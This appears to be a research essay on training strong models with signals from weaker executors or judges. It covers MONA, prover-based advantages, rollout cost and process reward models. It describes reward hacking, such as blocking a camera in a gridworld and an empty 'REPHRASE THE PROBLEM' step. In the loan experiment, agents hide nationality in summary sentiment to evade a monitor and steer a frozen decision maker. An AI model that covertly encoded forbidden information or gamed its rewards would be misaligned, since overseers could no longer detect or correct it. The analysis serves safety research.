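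Farquhar and colleagues tested inaccurate approval in a small gridworld. An agent has to push a block into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it sees a block fall in. The agent can cheat by covering the camera's view with one block and then scoring with both. For the approval signal, they took the value function of a policy that behaves as intended and added noise to it. The short-sighted agent behaved as intended more consistently when there was less noise. With a lot of noise, it had to optimise over more steps to do the task well, but at some settings it could still do so without blocking the camera. This is mildly encouraging about judges who are careless in a random way, because random noise favours no particular plan. A judge that likes impressive language makes the same mistake every time, and a strong model can learn to exploit it.

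### The capability ceiling

A plan that the executor cannot carry out gets zero reward, even if a more capable executor would succeed with it. If the executor fails on every plan in a group, all the advantages are zero too, and the strong model learns nothing from that group. Preference scores have a similar limit, since a plan gets no credit if the judge cannot recognize its merits, even if it would work well.

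The best-known example is AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game of its Go match against the grandmaster Lee Sedol. Top players first thought the move was a blunder, but after the game they understood that it was brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues write that such a move would be difficult or impossible to achieve with MONA, because the foresight behind it surprised humans, and a human overseer could not have predicted how much it would help.

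A rollout reward might have scored the move differently. To compute it, a strong human player would have taken over from AlphaGo right after the move, many times over. If the move improved the position for whoever played on, the human would have won more often, and the rollouts would have revealed value that the human judges missed. If it helped only with AlphaGo's own follow-up, the rollouts would have confirmed the judges' first impression. In practice, the claim that rollouts are better grounded in real outcomes means that the executor has to be able to use an idea but doesn't have to understand it.

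A judge, by contrast, can approve of work it could not do, because evaluating a plan is often easier than producing it or carrying it out. Someone who could never have found a proof may still be able to check it line by line. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues consider it too conservative to approve only plans that the overseer could complete. How much more the strong model can learn this way depends on how well the judge can tell ideas that are beyond it from ideas that merely sound that way. The judge in the exam example fails to do this, giving 0.9 to D and 0.5 to A.

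The ceiling is partly deliberate. Move 37 was safe to reward because the reward in Go is winning. Where the reward may be wrong, a strategy that nobody understands could be a discovery or could exploit a flaw in the grader. Farquhar and colleagues think humans cannot in general be relied on to notice that they are facing such a strategy, let alone tell which kind it is. A judge that marks down unfamiliar plans will reject some discoveries along with the exploits. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm an exploit could do and how much a discovery would be worth.

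Optimising over more steps usually raises the best performance an agent can reach, but not always. In a small decision problem that Farquhar and colleagues construct, an agent that looks one step ahead takes a path worth 91, while one that looks two steps ahead takes a path worth −91. MONA removes the incentive to look for multi-step hacks, but an agent can still prepare one by accident if the preparation happens to score well on its own.

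The ceiling is above the weak model's own level, because the theorem allows a policy that is better than the expert at every step. Trainers could raise it further by making the improved policy the next expert, but then the executor would no longer be frozen.

### Which weaker models give a useful signal

Setlur and colleagues worked out when a separate prover helps a model improve. Their analysis concerns steps in a solution, scored by the change in the prover's chance of success, but it applies equally to a choice between plans. For a small update to the policy $\pi$ with prover $\mu$, the improvement is at least proportional to

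$$\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\operatorname{Var}_{a\sim\pi}\left[A^{\mu}(s,a)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[A^{\mu}(s,a)\,A^{\pi}(s,a)\right]\Big]$$

where $A^\mu$ and $A^\pi$ are the advantages of an action for the prover and for the policy itself. The variance is large when the prover's success depends heavily on which action the policy takes. The other term is positive when the prover and the policy tend to benefit from the same actions, and negative when what helps one hinders the other. A good prover separates the policy's options clearly and does not disagree with it too much. Neither condition mentions strength, which is how a weaker prover can qualify. The proof assumes exact knowledge of both advantages and an idealised form of training.

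The exam executor meets both conditions. If we leave out C and the strong model writes A, B and D equally often, the executor's advantages are about −0.13, +0.37 and −0.23, with a variance of 0.07. The strong model's own advantages are +0.33, +0.18 and −0.52, and the average product of the two sets is about +0.05. The executor's advantage for A has the opposite sign to the strong model's, but its clearly negative advantage for D makes up for that.

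Setlur and colleagues add the prover's signal to the ordinary reward, so an action earns $Q^\pi + \alpha A^\mu$, where $\alpha$ is the weight on the prover. The strong model's own success favours plan A over plan B by 0.15, and the executor's advantage favours B over A by 0.5, so A wins as long as $\alpha$ is below 0.3. Including the strong model's own results therefore lets it learn the plan that works better for it, even when the executor does better with another, but this also brings back ordinary reinforcement learning. If the strong model can get the grader to reward plan C as reliably as the executor does, $Q^\pi$ will reward C too.

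Their experiments in 2024 used Gemma models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on mathematics problems. When they used the scores to guide a search for solutions, the 27-billion model did better with the 9-billion model as its prover than with itself, while the two smaller models did best with a prover one size up. In reinforcement learning, the 2-billion model was the best prover for both the 2-billion and the 9-billion policies. Accuracy was more than 6 per cent higher than with training on final answers alone, and sample efficiency was five to six times as high. Both provers they tried became weaker than the policy within a few updates but kept helping it improve. This is direct evidence that a frozen, weaker model can guide a stronger one. However, the separate network that predicted the prover's advantages was built on the 9-billion model, so the 2-billion prover's signal reached the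 policy through a larger model.

In one experiment, the reward was the prover's chance of success after a step, without subtracting its chance before the step. The policy learned to begin every answer with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". A capable prover is likely to succeed both before and after that line, so the empty step received a high reward, and the policy never recovered. Subtracting the earlier chance reduces the reward for such a step to about zero.

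Later work has clarified the conditions and cast some doubt on the gains. *Segment Policy Optimization* (2025) does not use the separate network. Its prover is the best of $N$ attempts by the current policy, so its chance of success can be calculated from the policy's own, $V^\pi$, as $1 - (1 - V^\pi)^N$. This avoids errors in the learned predictions, but this prover is stronger than the policy and changes with it, so it does not provide the protection of a frozen weak model.

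In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) trained a small model to find a path through a star-shaped graph with ten branches of ten nodes each, a task it initially never solved. Scores based on rollouts gave no signal, because no rollout succeeded. They then tried provers that solved the task about 65 and 85 per cent of the time. The steps now received non-zero scores in at least half of cases, but the model still failed, and its answers often degenerated into repeated characters. They suspect that the provers were too poorly aligned with the policy. Adding easier graphs with five branches of five nodes to the training set and rewarding only final answers did work. When the easier graphs had only two branches or very short ones, the model learned habits that did not transfer.

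A prover's success is also an imperfect guide to whether a step is correct. As *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out, a rollout can reach the right answer by an invalid route. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared models trained on three kinds of label to find faulty steps. On a benchmark for this skill, the model trained on human labels did best with the least data, the one trained on a language model's judgements came second, and the one trained on labels from rollouts did worst despite having the most data. The language model used as the judge had 72 billion parameters, so the result is little evidence about weak judges. Setlur and colleagues argue that correctness is the wrong target, since a trivial or even mistaken step can help a model reach the answer.

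Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) report the least favourable evidence in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*. They scored each segment of a solution by sampling continuations from it, then added this score to the ordinary reward. With a small weight on the score, the result was equivalent to training on final answers alone, within three percentage points. With a weight of 5, accuracy ended 12.4 points lower, even though the scores still pushed the model in almost exactly the direction given by an independent estimate. Agreement between prover and policy is therefore not enough if the policy optimises the prover's signal too hard, and the theorem of Setlur and colleagues does require smaller updates as the weight grows. However, the continuations came from the model being trained, and the 2024 analysis had already predicted that a model would gain nothing from serving as its own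 prover.

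## How many samples each signal needs

Caleb Biddulph claims that rollouts are less sample-efficient than asking for the weaker model's opinion. Each method produces labels (one score for one plan or step) by using tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. The claim conflates three quantities: the tokens used per label, the number of labels training needs before their errors average out, and the time trainers wait for each result. A rollout nearly always takes more tokens and time than a judgement of the same plan. Whether training on rollouts also takes more labels depends on how wrong the judge is, and in what way.

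### How much of a result comes from the plan

*Credit assignment* means working out which decision caused a result. Rollouts make it hard because the reward also depends on what the executor does after reading the plan, including its mistakes and its recoveries from a bad plan.

Suppose the strong model writes two plans equally often, and the executor succeeds with them 70 and 20 per cent of the time, like the plain and the ingenious exam plans above. The overall success rate is 45 per cent, so the variance of a single pass-or-fail result is 0.45 × 0.55, or about 0.25. The gap between the plans accounts for a quarter of that variance, and chance variation in the executor's runs accounts for the rest. Averaging eight runs per plan raises the gap's share of the variance to 73 per cent. If the plans succeed 55 and 50 per cent of the time, the gap's share is 0.25 per cent with one run and only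 2 per cent with eight.

A judge's score contains none of this luck.

### Telling two plans apart

When each rollout either passes or fails, the average of $K$ independent rollouts has variance

$$\operatorname{Var}(R) = \frac{p(1-p)}{K}$$

where $p$ is the executor's true chance of success with the plan. At $p = 0.5$ and $K = 8$, the standard error (the square root of the variance) is about 0.18. A plan that works half the time will then score 0.25 or less, or 0.75 or more, in 29 per cent of cases.

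To tell a plan with success rate $p_1$ from one with success rate $p_2$, trainers need roughly

$$K \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

rollouts of each. The 1.96 limits the risk of seeing a difference where there is none to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one. Telling 70 per cent from 20 per cent takes about 12 rollouts per plan. (The formula is an approximation, and a stricter version gives 15.) Telling 55 per cent from 50 per cent takes about 1,560.

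Reinforcement learning can use far fewer runs per pair than that second number, because it doesn't have to determine which plan is better in every pair. If trainers run each of those two plans once, the better one wins 27.5 per cent of the time, the worse one wins 22.5 per cent of the time, and otherwise they tie. The update is therefore slightly more likely to favour the better plan than the worse one. Suppose the better plan is better because of a habit that carries over to other tasks, such as checking for clashes after every exam. If the habit helps by a similar amount on every task, one run per plan on 1,560 different tasks gives about as much evidence about it as 1,560 runs per plan on one task.

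It follows that trainers should usually prefer many plans with few runs each. For a fixed token budget, the update is least noisy at about

$$K^* = \sqrt{\frac{c_{\text{plan}}}{c_{\text{run}}} \cdot \frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}}$$

where $c_{\text{plan}}$ and $c_{\text{run}}$ are the tokens it takes to write a plan and to run it once, $\sigma^2$ is the variance from the executor's luck in one run, and $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true success rates between plans. With a plan of 300 tokens and a run of 3,800, the 70 and 20 per cent pair gives a $K^*$ below 1, so one run per plan is best. The 55 and 50 per cent pair gives about 6, but settling for one run would cost only some 5 per cent more for the same precision. The formula treats every plan as having an equally large effect on the update, which is only roughly true.

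More runs per label can still be worthwhile when they also improve credit assignment. *VinePPO* (2024) describes a training method for mathematics problems that samples $K$ fresh continuations from the model after each step of its solution. Their average success estimates how promising the solution is so far. PPO, the standard algorithm used for comparison, predicts these values with a separate network. Test accuracy improved as $K$ went from 1 to 3 to 9. Each iteration took up to five times as long as PPO's for a model with 1.1 billion parameters and up to twice as long for one with 7 billion. But each update was better, so the smaller model matched PPO's best accuracy in about a third of the time and the larger one in about two thirds. The continuations came from the model being trained, so the experiment is evidence about noisy labels in general and doesn't show how useful a weak executor's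 labels are.

### Noise and bias

If a judge's score for a plan is off by $b$ on average, and its ratings also vary with variance $v$ from one request to the next, then the average of $M$ ratings has an expected squared error of

$$b^2 + \frac{v}{M}$$

which never falls below $b^2$. For a rollout average, the corresponding error is $p(1-p)/K$, which goes to zero. At $p = 0.5$, a judge with $b = 0.1$ and no noise is as accurate as 25 rollouts. With $b = 0.2$ it is worth about 6, and with $b = 0.05$ it is worth 100. A single rollout is no better than a judge that is off by 0.5.

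So for one plan, Biddulph's claim holds even when the judge is quite poor. But squared error is a lenient test. If a judge gives every plan 0.5, its error on middling plans will be small, but the strong model will learn nothing from it.

A judge can also need fewer samples than rollouts early in training but become the less accurate teacher once training pools evidence over thousands of plans. Part of a judge's error is specific to each plan and averages out, much like random variation in the executor's results. Another part is tied to some feature that the strong model can repeat, such as a confident tone, and does not average out. Suppose the feature adds 0.1 to the judge's score and nothing to the plan's actual value. After 25 plans, the rollouts and the judge are about equally accurate about the feature. After 2,500, the rollouts' squared error is 0.0001, while the judge's is still 0.01.

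*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) contains a clear example of a repeatable bias. A vision-language model compared pairs of images to decide which showed more progress on a robot task, and the researchers presented every pair in both orders. An unbiased judge would pick the second image half the time, but this one favoured it in at least 80 per cent of its choices in all four of one benchmark's environments. If it had expressed a preference every time, it could have chosen the same image in both orders for at most 40 per cent of pairs. Repeating the question in the same order would never reveal this bias. The researchers could cancel it by using both orders, but only because they knew which bias to look for.

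Rollouts have a similar error floor if the strong model will later work alone. If the strong model's success rate differs from the executor's by $d$, the error of a rollout average becomes $p(1-p)/K + d^2$.

### A short task and a long one

The short task in this example is a competition mathematics problem. In *TRACES* (2026), a study of stopping models' reasoning early, a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters averaged about 96 steps of 34 tokens on a set of such problems, or roughly 3,300 tokens per solution. The problem takes 200 tokens, the plan takes 300, and the judge writes 500 tokens of reasoning before it gives a rating. In the long task, the executor works for four hours and processes 2 million tokens. The task description takes 2,000 tokens, the plan takes 3,000, and the judge writes 2,000. All these figures are illustrative except the length of the mathematics solution. The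 table gives the total number of tokens, read and written, needed to score eight plans for one task.

| Method of scoring eight plans | Short task | Four-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Eight rollouts per plan | 243,000 tokens | 128 million tokens |
| One rollout per plan | 30,000 tokens | 16 million tokens |
| One rating per plan | 8,000 tokens | 56,000 tokens |
| Every pair compared, in both orders | 73,000 tokens | 560,000 tokens |

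On the short task, eight rollouts per plan take about 30 times as much compute as ratings, and one rollout per plan takes about four times as much. Many trainers would accept that for a signal that comes from real results. If the judge compares plans in pairs instead of rating them, it no longer uses less compute than single rollouts, because eight plans make 28 pairs and each pair needs two questions. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives the compute needed for pairwise comparison as the reason for mainly using numerical scores in training that samples groups of outputs.

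On the four-hour task, the ratio for eight rollouts per plan rises to about 2,300. Time may matter more than tokens. Even if all the rollouts run at once, the rewards for each update take four hours to arrive, so 500 updates in sequence take 2,000 hours, or 83 days. Running fewer rollouts uses fewer tokens but doesn't shorten that time. Trainers can begin the next batch before the last one finishes, but then they update the model on plans that an older version of it wrote.

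Some long tasks rule out repeated rollouts. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) points out that an agent that has sent an email or deleted a file cannot return to the starting point and try again. The agents that most need step-by-step evaluation are therefore the hardest to evaluate with repeated rollouts. Resettable copies of the environment help with files but not with people. For dialogue with real users, *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) has a judge rate the conversation so far and accepts the extra label noise. It suggests calibrating the judge or using several, though using several helps only where their mistakes differ.

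Scoring every step takes much more compute than scoring whole plans. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of eight rollouts from each step of a ten-step solution, which makes 80 rollouts. Doubling the length of a solution quadruples the compute, because there are twice as many steps to start from and the rollouts are on average twice as long. This is why *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) instead tries to improve learned predictions of value. On problems from the AIME, a harder mathematics contest, *TRACES* counted about 469 steps and 13,000 tokens per solution for a 14-billion-parameter model. Eight rollouts from every step would take about 24 million tokens for a single solution.

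### Labels from rollouts and labels from a judge

Researchers have compared the two kinds of label most directly in mathematics, where the labels train a *process reward model*, which scores each step of a solution. Rollout labels for this purpose go back to *Math-Shepherd* (2023). *Math-Shepherd* defines a good step as one that can lead to the right answer, an idea it took from Monte Carlo tree search. A "completer" model finishes the solution several times from that step, and under the simplest rule the step counts as correct if any attempt reaches that answer.

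On 160 steps that the researchers checked by hand, the rule was right 86 per cent of the time with four completions per step, but it became less accurate with more. They attributed the decline to false positives, which do become more likely as completions are added. If the completer has a 10 per cent chance of reaching the right answer from a faulty step, at least one of four attempts will succeed in 34 per cent of cases, and at least one of eight in 57 per cent. Scoring each step by its share of successful attempts avoids this problem, and those scores did move closer to human labels with more samples.

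*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* has the closest thing to a controlled test, because the Qwen team used both rollouts and the judge to label the same 860,000 solutions. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first mistake in a solution, the average scores were 40.1 for training on rollout labels, 46.5 for the judge's labels and 56.5 for human labels. The score combines accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions. Rollout labels did better than the judge's on grade-school problems, by 74.0 to 60.9, but the judge's labels did better on olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH, by 36.1 to 19.8.

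The order reversed when the same models picked the best of eight solutions and success was measured by the final answer. Models trained on rollout labels scored 65.9 per cent, those trained on the judge's labels 65.3 and those trained on human labels 64.9. The differences are small, and taking the most common of the eight answers did better than all three, at 66.2. The Qwen team attributes the reversal to the many solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, which are rewarded when only the final answer counts and penalised when the task is to find mistakes. If success matters more than flawless steps, as Setlur and colleagues argue, the ProcessBench result is weaker evidence against rollout rewards than it looks.

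Later work has confirmed that rollout labels are a biased measure of correctness. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared labels from eight completions with human labels, using seven completers from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Agreement ranged from 61 to 67 per cent. It was 63 per cent for the largest completer, lower than for the smallest, and sampling more completions did not eliminate the disagreement. In one case, a model trained on rollout labels gave 88.9 out of 100 to a step that treats 481 as prime, although 481 is 13 × 37.

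Xie and colleagues then had a language model check whether each successful completion had corrected the step in question, and they counted those that had as failures. With judges of 7 and 14 billion parameters, this raised agreement to between 67 and 71 per cent. A fairly small judge removed an error that extra rollouts could not, but Xie and colleagues did not use the improved labels in reinforcement learning.

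Ding and colleagues found that a completer that rarely solves a problem tends to fail even from a correct partial solution, which makes its labels too low, while a capable one repairs mistakes, which makes its labels too high. Their correction divides the completer's success rate from a step by its success rate on the whole problem, capped at 1. If a completer solves a problem 40 per cent of the time and succeeds 20 per cent of the time from a given step, the step gets 0.5. This makes labels from completers of different strength more comparable, but it cannot help where the completer never succeeds.

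Judge labels have also improved. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model without rollouts, correct answers or human labels. They used the probabilities that a 14-billion-parameter model assigned to "correct" and "incorrect" after each step, and scored several solutions together so that each gave context for the others. The reward model learned to find the most plausible set of first mistakes. It located first mistakes up to 15 percentage points more accurately than the 14-billion-parameter model did when judging solutions one at a time. In reinforcement learning, it was also more resistant to reward hacking than a reward model trained on ground-truth step labels, though some hacking remained. For one policy with 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy ended 4 per cent higher than with training on checked final answers. The judge was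 much larger than that policy, so the result does not show whether the method works with a weak judge.

The two kinds of label can also be combined. The Qwen team kept only the solutions where rollouts and the judge agreed on where the mistake was, which left about 40 per cent of the data. Training on that subset gave the same performance on ProcessBench as training on the judge's full set. *Unveiling Chain of Step Reasoning for Vision-Language Models with Fine-grained Rewards* (2025) mixes 100,000 solutions labelled by rollouts with 100,000 labelled by GPT-4o. Training on the resulting scores beat training on final answers by 0.8 to 1.7 points on three benchmarks, but the experiments don't show which source contributed more.

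### Ways to use fewer rollouts

The simplest way to reduce the number of rollouts needed is to share one baseline among all the plans for a task, which takes no extra rollouts. If plans succeed 90 per cent of the time, the raw rewards have a mean square of 0.9. Subtracting the average reduces this to 0.09 and removes most of the noise in the update. Trainers can also give every plan the same test data and starting conditions, so that an unusually hard case affects all the plans equally. If this gives two plans' results a correlation of 0.5, telling them apart takes half as many rollouts.

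Early stopping saves more but can distort the reward. Suppose trainers plan eight runs per plan but stop and give a score of 0 if the first two fail. A plan with a 20 per cent success rate then needs 4.2 runs on average, and one with a 70 per cent rate needs 7.5. Their average scores would be about 0.10 and 0.65, whereas full testing would give 0.20 and 0.70. The better plan still scores higher in this example, but the gap grows, and any plan that is hard to start but reliable afterwards gets an unfairly low score.

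Trainers can find the first faulty step by testing the middle of the solution, then the middle of whichever half must contain the mistake, and so on. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes this as the method used by OmegaPRM, an earlier system. Ten steps need about four tests instead of ten, and 469 steps need about nine. The search relies on rollouts succeeding before a mistake and failing after it, so an executor that repairs mistakes can lead the search into the wrong half.

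Some rollouts are also more informative than others. If all eight plans for a task have a 95 per cent chance of success and get one run each, all eight will pass in 66 per cent of cases, which leaves nothing to compare. At 50 per cent, all eight will get the same result in fewer than 1 per cent of cases. Trainers can therefore estimate success rates first and concentrate on tasks with intermediate rates. Ding and colleagues were similarly selective when labelling steps. They ran step-by-step rollouts only on wrong solutions to problems that the completer usually solved, where its labels were most reliable, and accepted correct solutions to such problems without further checks. With a 1.5-billion-parameter completer, their method used 6 per cent of the usual inference compute and produced better training data.

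Trainers can also replace most rollouts with a *learned predictor* of their results, as Setlur and colleagues did. Each forecast takes about as much compute as a judge's rating. In the budget above, where each update uses eight plans and eight runs of each plan, a predictor trained on 50,000 rollouts saves as many rollouts as its training used after about 780 updates, provided that it stays accurate for that long. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* lists two early examples from mathematics, SORM and OVM. For agents, *AgentPRM* (2025) reports that such a predictor gave steadier reinforcement learning than competing reward models on two simulated tasks, with a 3-billion-parameter model.

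*VinePPO* reports that PPO's value network looked well trained by the usual measure, explaining 70 to 90 per cent of the variance in results. But when the researchers sampled five possible next steps from the same point, the network picked the best one at close to chance for most of the training. One likely explanation is that it had learned which problems were easy, which accounts for much of the variance but doesn't help compare options within a problem. A predictor of rollout rewards would therefore need testing on how well it compares plans for the same task.

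The fresh rollouts in *VinePPO* were much better at this ranking. Between 70 and 90 per cent of their value estimates also fell within 0.05 of a reference value from 256 samples, compared with at most about 65 per cent for the network. This is less impressive than it sounds because most of the accurate estimates must have come from solutions already nearly certain to succeed or fail. With nine rollouts and a true value of 0.5, the nearest possible averages are 4/9 and 5/9, and both miss by more than 0.05.

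Newer predictors are designed to use more of what a language model knows. *StepWiser* (2025) trains a judge to reason in words before giving its verdict, and uses rollout results to determine whether the verdict was right. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* needs no separate reward model, because it derives scores from an agent already trained with reinforcement learning and from the reference model used in that training. These scores predicted success and failure on agent tasks better than a powerful commercial judge did. Both methods produce a label with about as little compute as asking a model for its opinion, while keeping the label tied to real results, including those obtained by hacks.

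## How a strong model can steer a weak executor

A rollout reward depends on what the executor does with the plan, so a strong model can raise it either by giving better advice or by pushing the executor towards something the grader scores too highly. Training reinforces both equally. Farquhar and colleagues looked for the second effect in an experiment on loan applications. Their experiment is the closest thing to a direct test of whether to score a plan by running a frozen model on it or by asking for an opinion.

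### The loan task

The agent, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model, works in two steps. First it reads an application for a $5,000 loan and lists the factors that matter, without commenting on the decision. Its prompt states that a future decision maker will see only this summary. Then the agent receives the summary without the application and answers "accept" or "reject". The designers don't want the applicant's nationality to affect the decision.

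The experimenters generated the data so that ignoring nationality lowers the reward. Each applicant gets a random age, income, gender, education and occupation, and expenses that differ from income by random noise with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of income. The label is "accept" if income exceeds expenses and "reject" otherwise. The experimenters then flipped a random 30 per cent of the labels, and made every applicant labelled "accept" Welsh and every applicant labelled "reject" English. As a result, comparing income with expenses predicts the label correctly only 70 per cent of the time, while nationality always predicts it correctly.

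A decision that matches the label earns +1 and any other earns −1. An agent that relies on cash flow alone can expect

$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-1) = 0.4$$

while an agent that knows the nationality can earn 1. Nothing else in the application helps, so an average clearly above 0.4 already suggests that nationality is getting through.

A monitor, another frozen Gemini 1.5 Flash model, reads the summary and rates from 0 to 10 how much it mentions or alludes to nationality. The summary's reward is this rating times −0.1, so a summary that openly uses nationality to guide the decision receives a reward of −1. The monitor sees everything the agent writes because the agent has no private scratchpad.

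The experimenters also tested directly whether nationality caused the decisions. They swapped the nationality in each application, kept everything else the same, including the label, and measured the reward again. The reward would stay the same for an agent that uses only cash flow and fall from 1 to −1 for one that uses only nationality.

### Three ways to reward the summary

Under ordinary RL, the reward for the decision also counted towards the summary. Across five random seeds, the agents scored well above 0.4, a result Farquhar and colleagues call near-perfect in their blog post. Swapping the nationality greatly reduced the score. The monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 out of 1. The agents had learned to convey nationality through the sentiment of the summary, describing the same facts in a more negative or questioning way when the applicant was English.

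The monitor seems to have had little to do with this. In one experiment, the team accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, so it rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality. The agent still conveyed nationality through sentiment rather than openly. Farquhar and colleagues think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before training, and that this shaped what it tried.

Under MONA, the monitor's score was the only reward for the summary, and the reward for the decision trained only the decision. Again with five seeds, the agents scored about 0.4, and swapping the nationality made no difference.

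The third version kept MONA's short-sighted training but changed where the approval came from. A frozen decision maker read each summary and accepted or rejected the loan, and the reward for that decision became the summary's approval. This is a rollout reward in which the executor takes only one action. The swapping test showed that nationality was again affecting the agents' loan decisions. According to Farquhar and colleagues, the agents quickly learned to put nationality into the sentiment of the summary, which led the frozen decision maker to use it implicitly. The paper describes this result only qualitatively and gives no number of seeds, so it establishes that the hack returned but not how strong it was.

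The frozen decision maker had nothing to refuse, because its task was just to read a summary and make a decision. The agent's own prompt for the second step includes a warning that the summary may contain opinion or commentary, and an instruction to make its own decision from the factors. If the frozen model had the same prompt, which seems likely, the warning did not prevent the steering.

#### What the MONA version leaves open

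With MONA, the agent improved mainly by learning to make better decisions in the second step. It had very little to learn from in the first step, because the monitor checked only for nationality and its penalties were close to zero. MONA's success here is therefore not evidence that training on a judge's opinion produces good summaries.

An appendix shows how much this mattered. Farquhar and colleagues gave the agent's summaries to a frozen Gemini 1.5 Flash model and calculated a "learned decision advantage":

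$$\frac{R_{\text{agent}} - R_{\text{frozen}}}{R_{\text{agent}}}$$

where $R_{\text{agent}}$ is the agent's reward for its own decisions and $R_{\text{frozen}}$ is the frozen model's reward for decisions based on the same summaries. For MONA this was about 50 per cent. If the agent earned 0.4, the frozen model earned about 0.2, which means it matched the label about 60 per cent of the time. Developers who trained a summariser this way and left the decisions to the frozen model would therefore get about half the reward that cash flow allows.

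A rollout reward rewards the agent for closing that gap. Clearer summaries could raise the frozen model's reward from 0.2 to 0.4 without any hack, but the reward keeps rising past 0.4 if the summaries also convey nationality. The experiment therefore compares a judge that taught the agent little about helping the decision maker with a rollout reward that also taught it to convey nationality. A fairer comparison would have used a judge that rated how clearly each summary presented the applicant's finances.

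For ordinary RL, the learned decision advantage started low and rose to about the same level as MONA's. Farquhar and colleagues infer that the agent first exploited how an untrained model already reacts to a summary, then found a better hack in which its two steps worked together. The low starting value means little by itself, because the agent and the frozen model were the same model before training. The later rise suggests that the agent became better at reading its own hints, and that this somewhat reduced the frozen model's performance.

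Freezing the executor prevents this later stage, because a frozen model cannot learn a private code. But the agent can still use any reaction the executor already has.

### Was the executor weaker?

The frozen decision maker was probably no smaller than the agent. The paper does not name the model used for the rollout version, but the one in the appendix was the agent's own base model. If the rollout version used that model too, the executor was weaker only because it had not been trained on the loan task.

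The experiment is good evidence that freezing an executor does not prevent steering, but much weaker evidence about steering by a strong model that is far more capable than the executor. A smaller executor might miss a slight change in tone, but it might also be worse with figures and rely more on the general impression a summary makes. The estimate of 60 per cent slightly supports the second possibility, since comparing income with expenses would be right 70 per cent of the time. Either the frozen model did not make that comparison reliably or the summaries did not always make it easy.

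Steering may also be easier when the two models share the same pretraining, because a summary that sounds discouraging to the strong model will probably sound discouraging to the executor too. An executor from another model family could react differently, so the strong model might take longer to learn to steer it. But training on that executor's results would still reinforce whatever wording influences it.

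The loan task is unusually easy to exploit this way. There are only two nationalities and two possible decisions, so the agent only has to convey one yes-or-no fact to change the outcome. Sentiment can do that, but it could hardly guide an executor through a hack that takes twenty specific commands. The paper does not repeat the task with executors of several sizes or with decisions that need more information, which would show how far the result extends.

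### The path through the executor

Farquhar and colleagues use a causal influence diagram to explain how the training methods differ. This is a graph with one node for the agent's decision, others for the things it might affect, and utility nodes for the rewards that training maximises. An arrow means that one node directly influences another.

The paper uses an existing criterion for such diagrams. The diagram allows the agent to have a control incentive over a quantity $X$ exactly when there is a path of arrows

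$$\text{decision} \rightarrow X \rightarrow \text{utility}$$

which may pass through other nodes on the way. The paper's Theorem 3.1, which says what each kind of agent has an incentive to control, follows from tracing these paths. For ordinary RL, an action $a_i$ influences a later reward $r_j$ through all the states in between:

$$a_i \rightarrow s_i \rightarrow s_{i+1} \rightarrow \dots \rightarrow s_j \rightarrow r_j$$

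Every reward on the right counts towards the training of $a_i$, so the agent can have an incentive to control all these states and rewards. With MONA, the only paths to a utility node are

$$a_i \rightarrow s_i \rightarrow r^I_i \qquad \text{and} \qquad a_i \rightarrow s_i \rightarrow r^A_i$$

where $r^I_i$ is the immediate reward and $r^A_i$ is the approval. In the loan task, $s_i$ contains the finished summary. The summary still affects the later decision, but no arrow leads from that decision back to the summary's reward. The agent therefore gains nothing in training by influencing it.

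The paper does not state the theorem for rollouts, but the same criterion applies. Let $e$ be the executor's action, $s'$ the state it produces and $r'$ the reward the grader gives. Because the approval is now calculated from $r'$, there is a longer path:

$$a_i \rightarrow s_i \rightarrow e \rightarrow s' \rightarrow r' \rightarrow r^A_i$$

The strong model can now have an incentive to control the executor's action, that action's consequences and the grader's response. In the loan task, the summary affects the frozen model's decision, the decision affects the reward, and the reward affects whether the summary is approved.

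The strong model's later actions are not on this path. Farquhar and colleagues write that a rollout removes the agent's incentive to coordinate with its future self, but not its incentive to coordinate with the frozen model. In a longer task, the path contains many executor actions, and the plan might influence the result through each of them.

The diagram shows that there is no incentive under MONA, whatever the details of the task, because there is no path. Rollouts do have a path, but that only makes an incentive possible. If an executor ignored sentiment completely, the diagram would still have an arrow from the summary to its decision, but putting nationality into the sentiment would not increase the reward. The loan experiment is needed to show that a real language model does react to sentiment.

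The proof also assumes that no information about later results reaches the approval. In his interview with Filan, Lindner discussed an overseer who foresees that an action will lead to a high reward but not that the route to it is bad. Filan pointed out that approval works if the overseer foresees both or neither, but fails if the overseer foresees only the reward. Lindner agreed. He thought this case was unlikely with a person thinking ahead but accepted that it could happen with a prediction market. A rollout reward always has this problem, because it includes the grader's score but not how the executor earned it.

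### When the grader is right

The loan labels were designed to favour a forbidden use of nationality, so arguably any training method would go wrong with them. If the labels instead followed cash flow exactly and nationality were random, conveying nationality would earn no reward. The agent could then raise the frozen model's score only by helping it see whether income exceeds expenses. A gloomy summary for an applicant who overspends would still steer the executor, but towards the decision the designers want.

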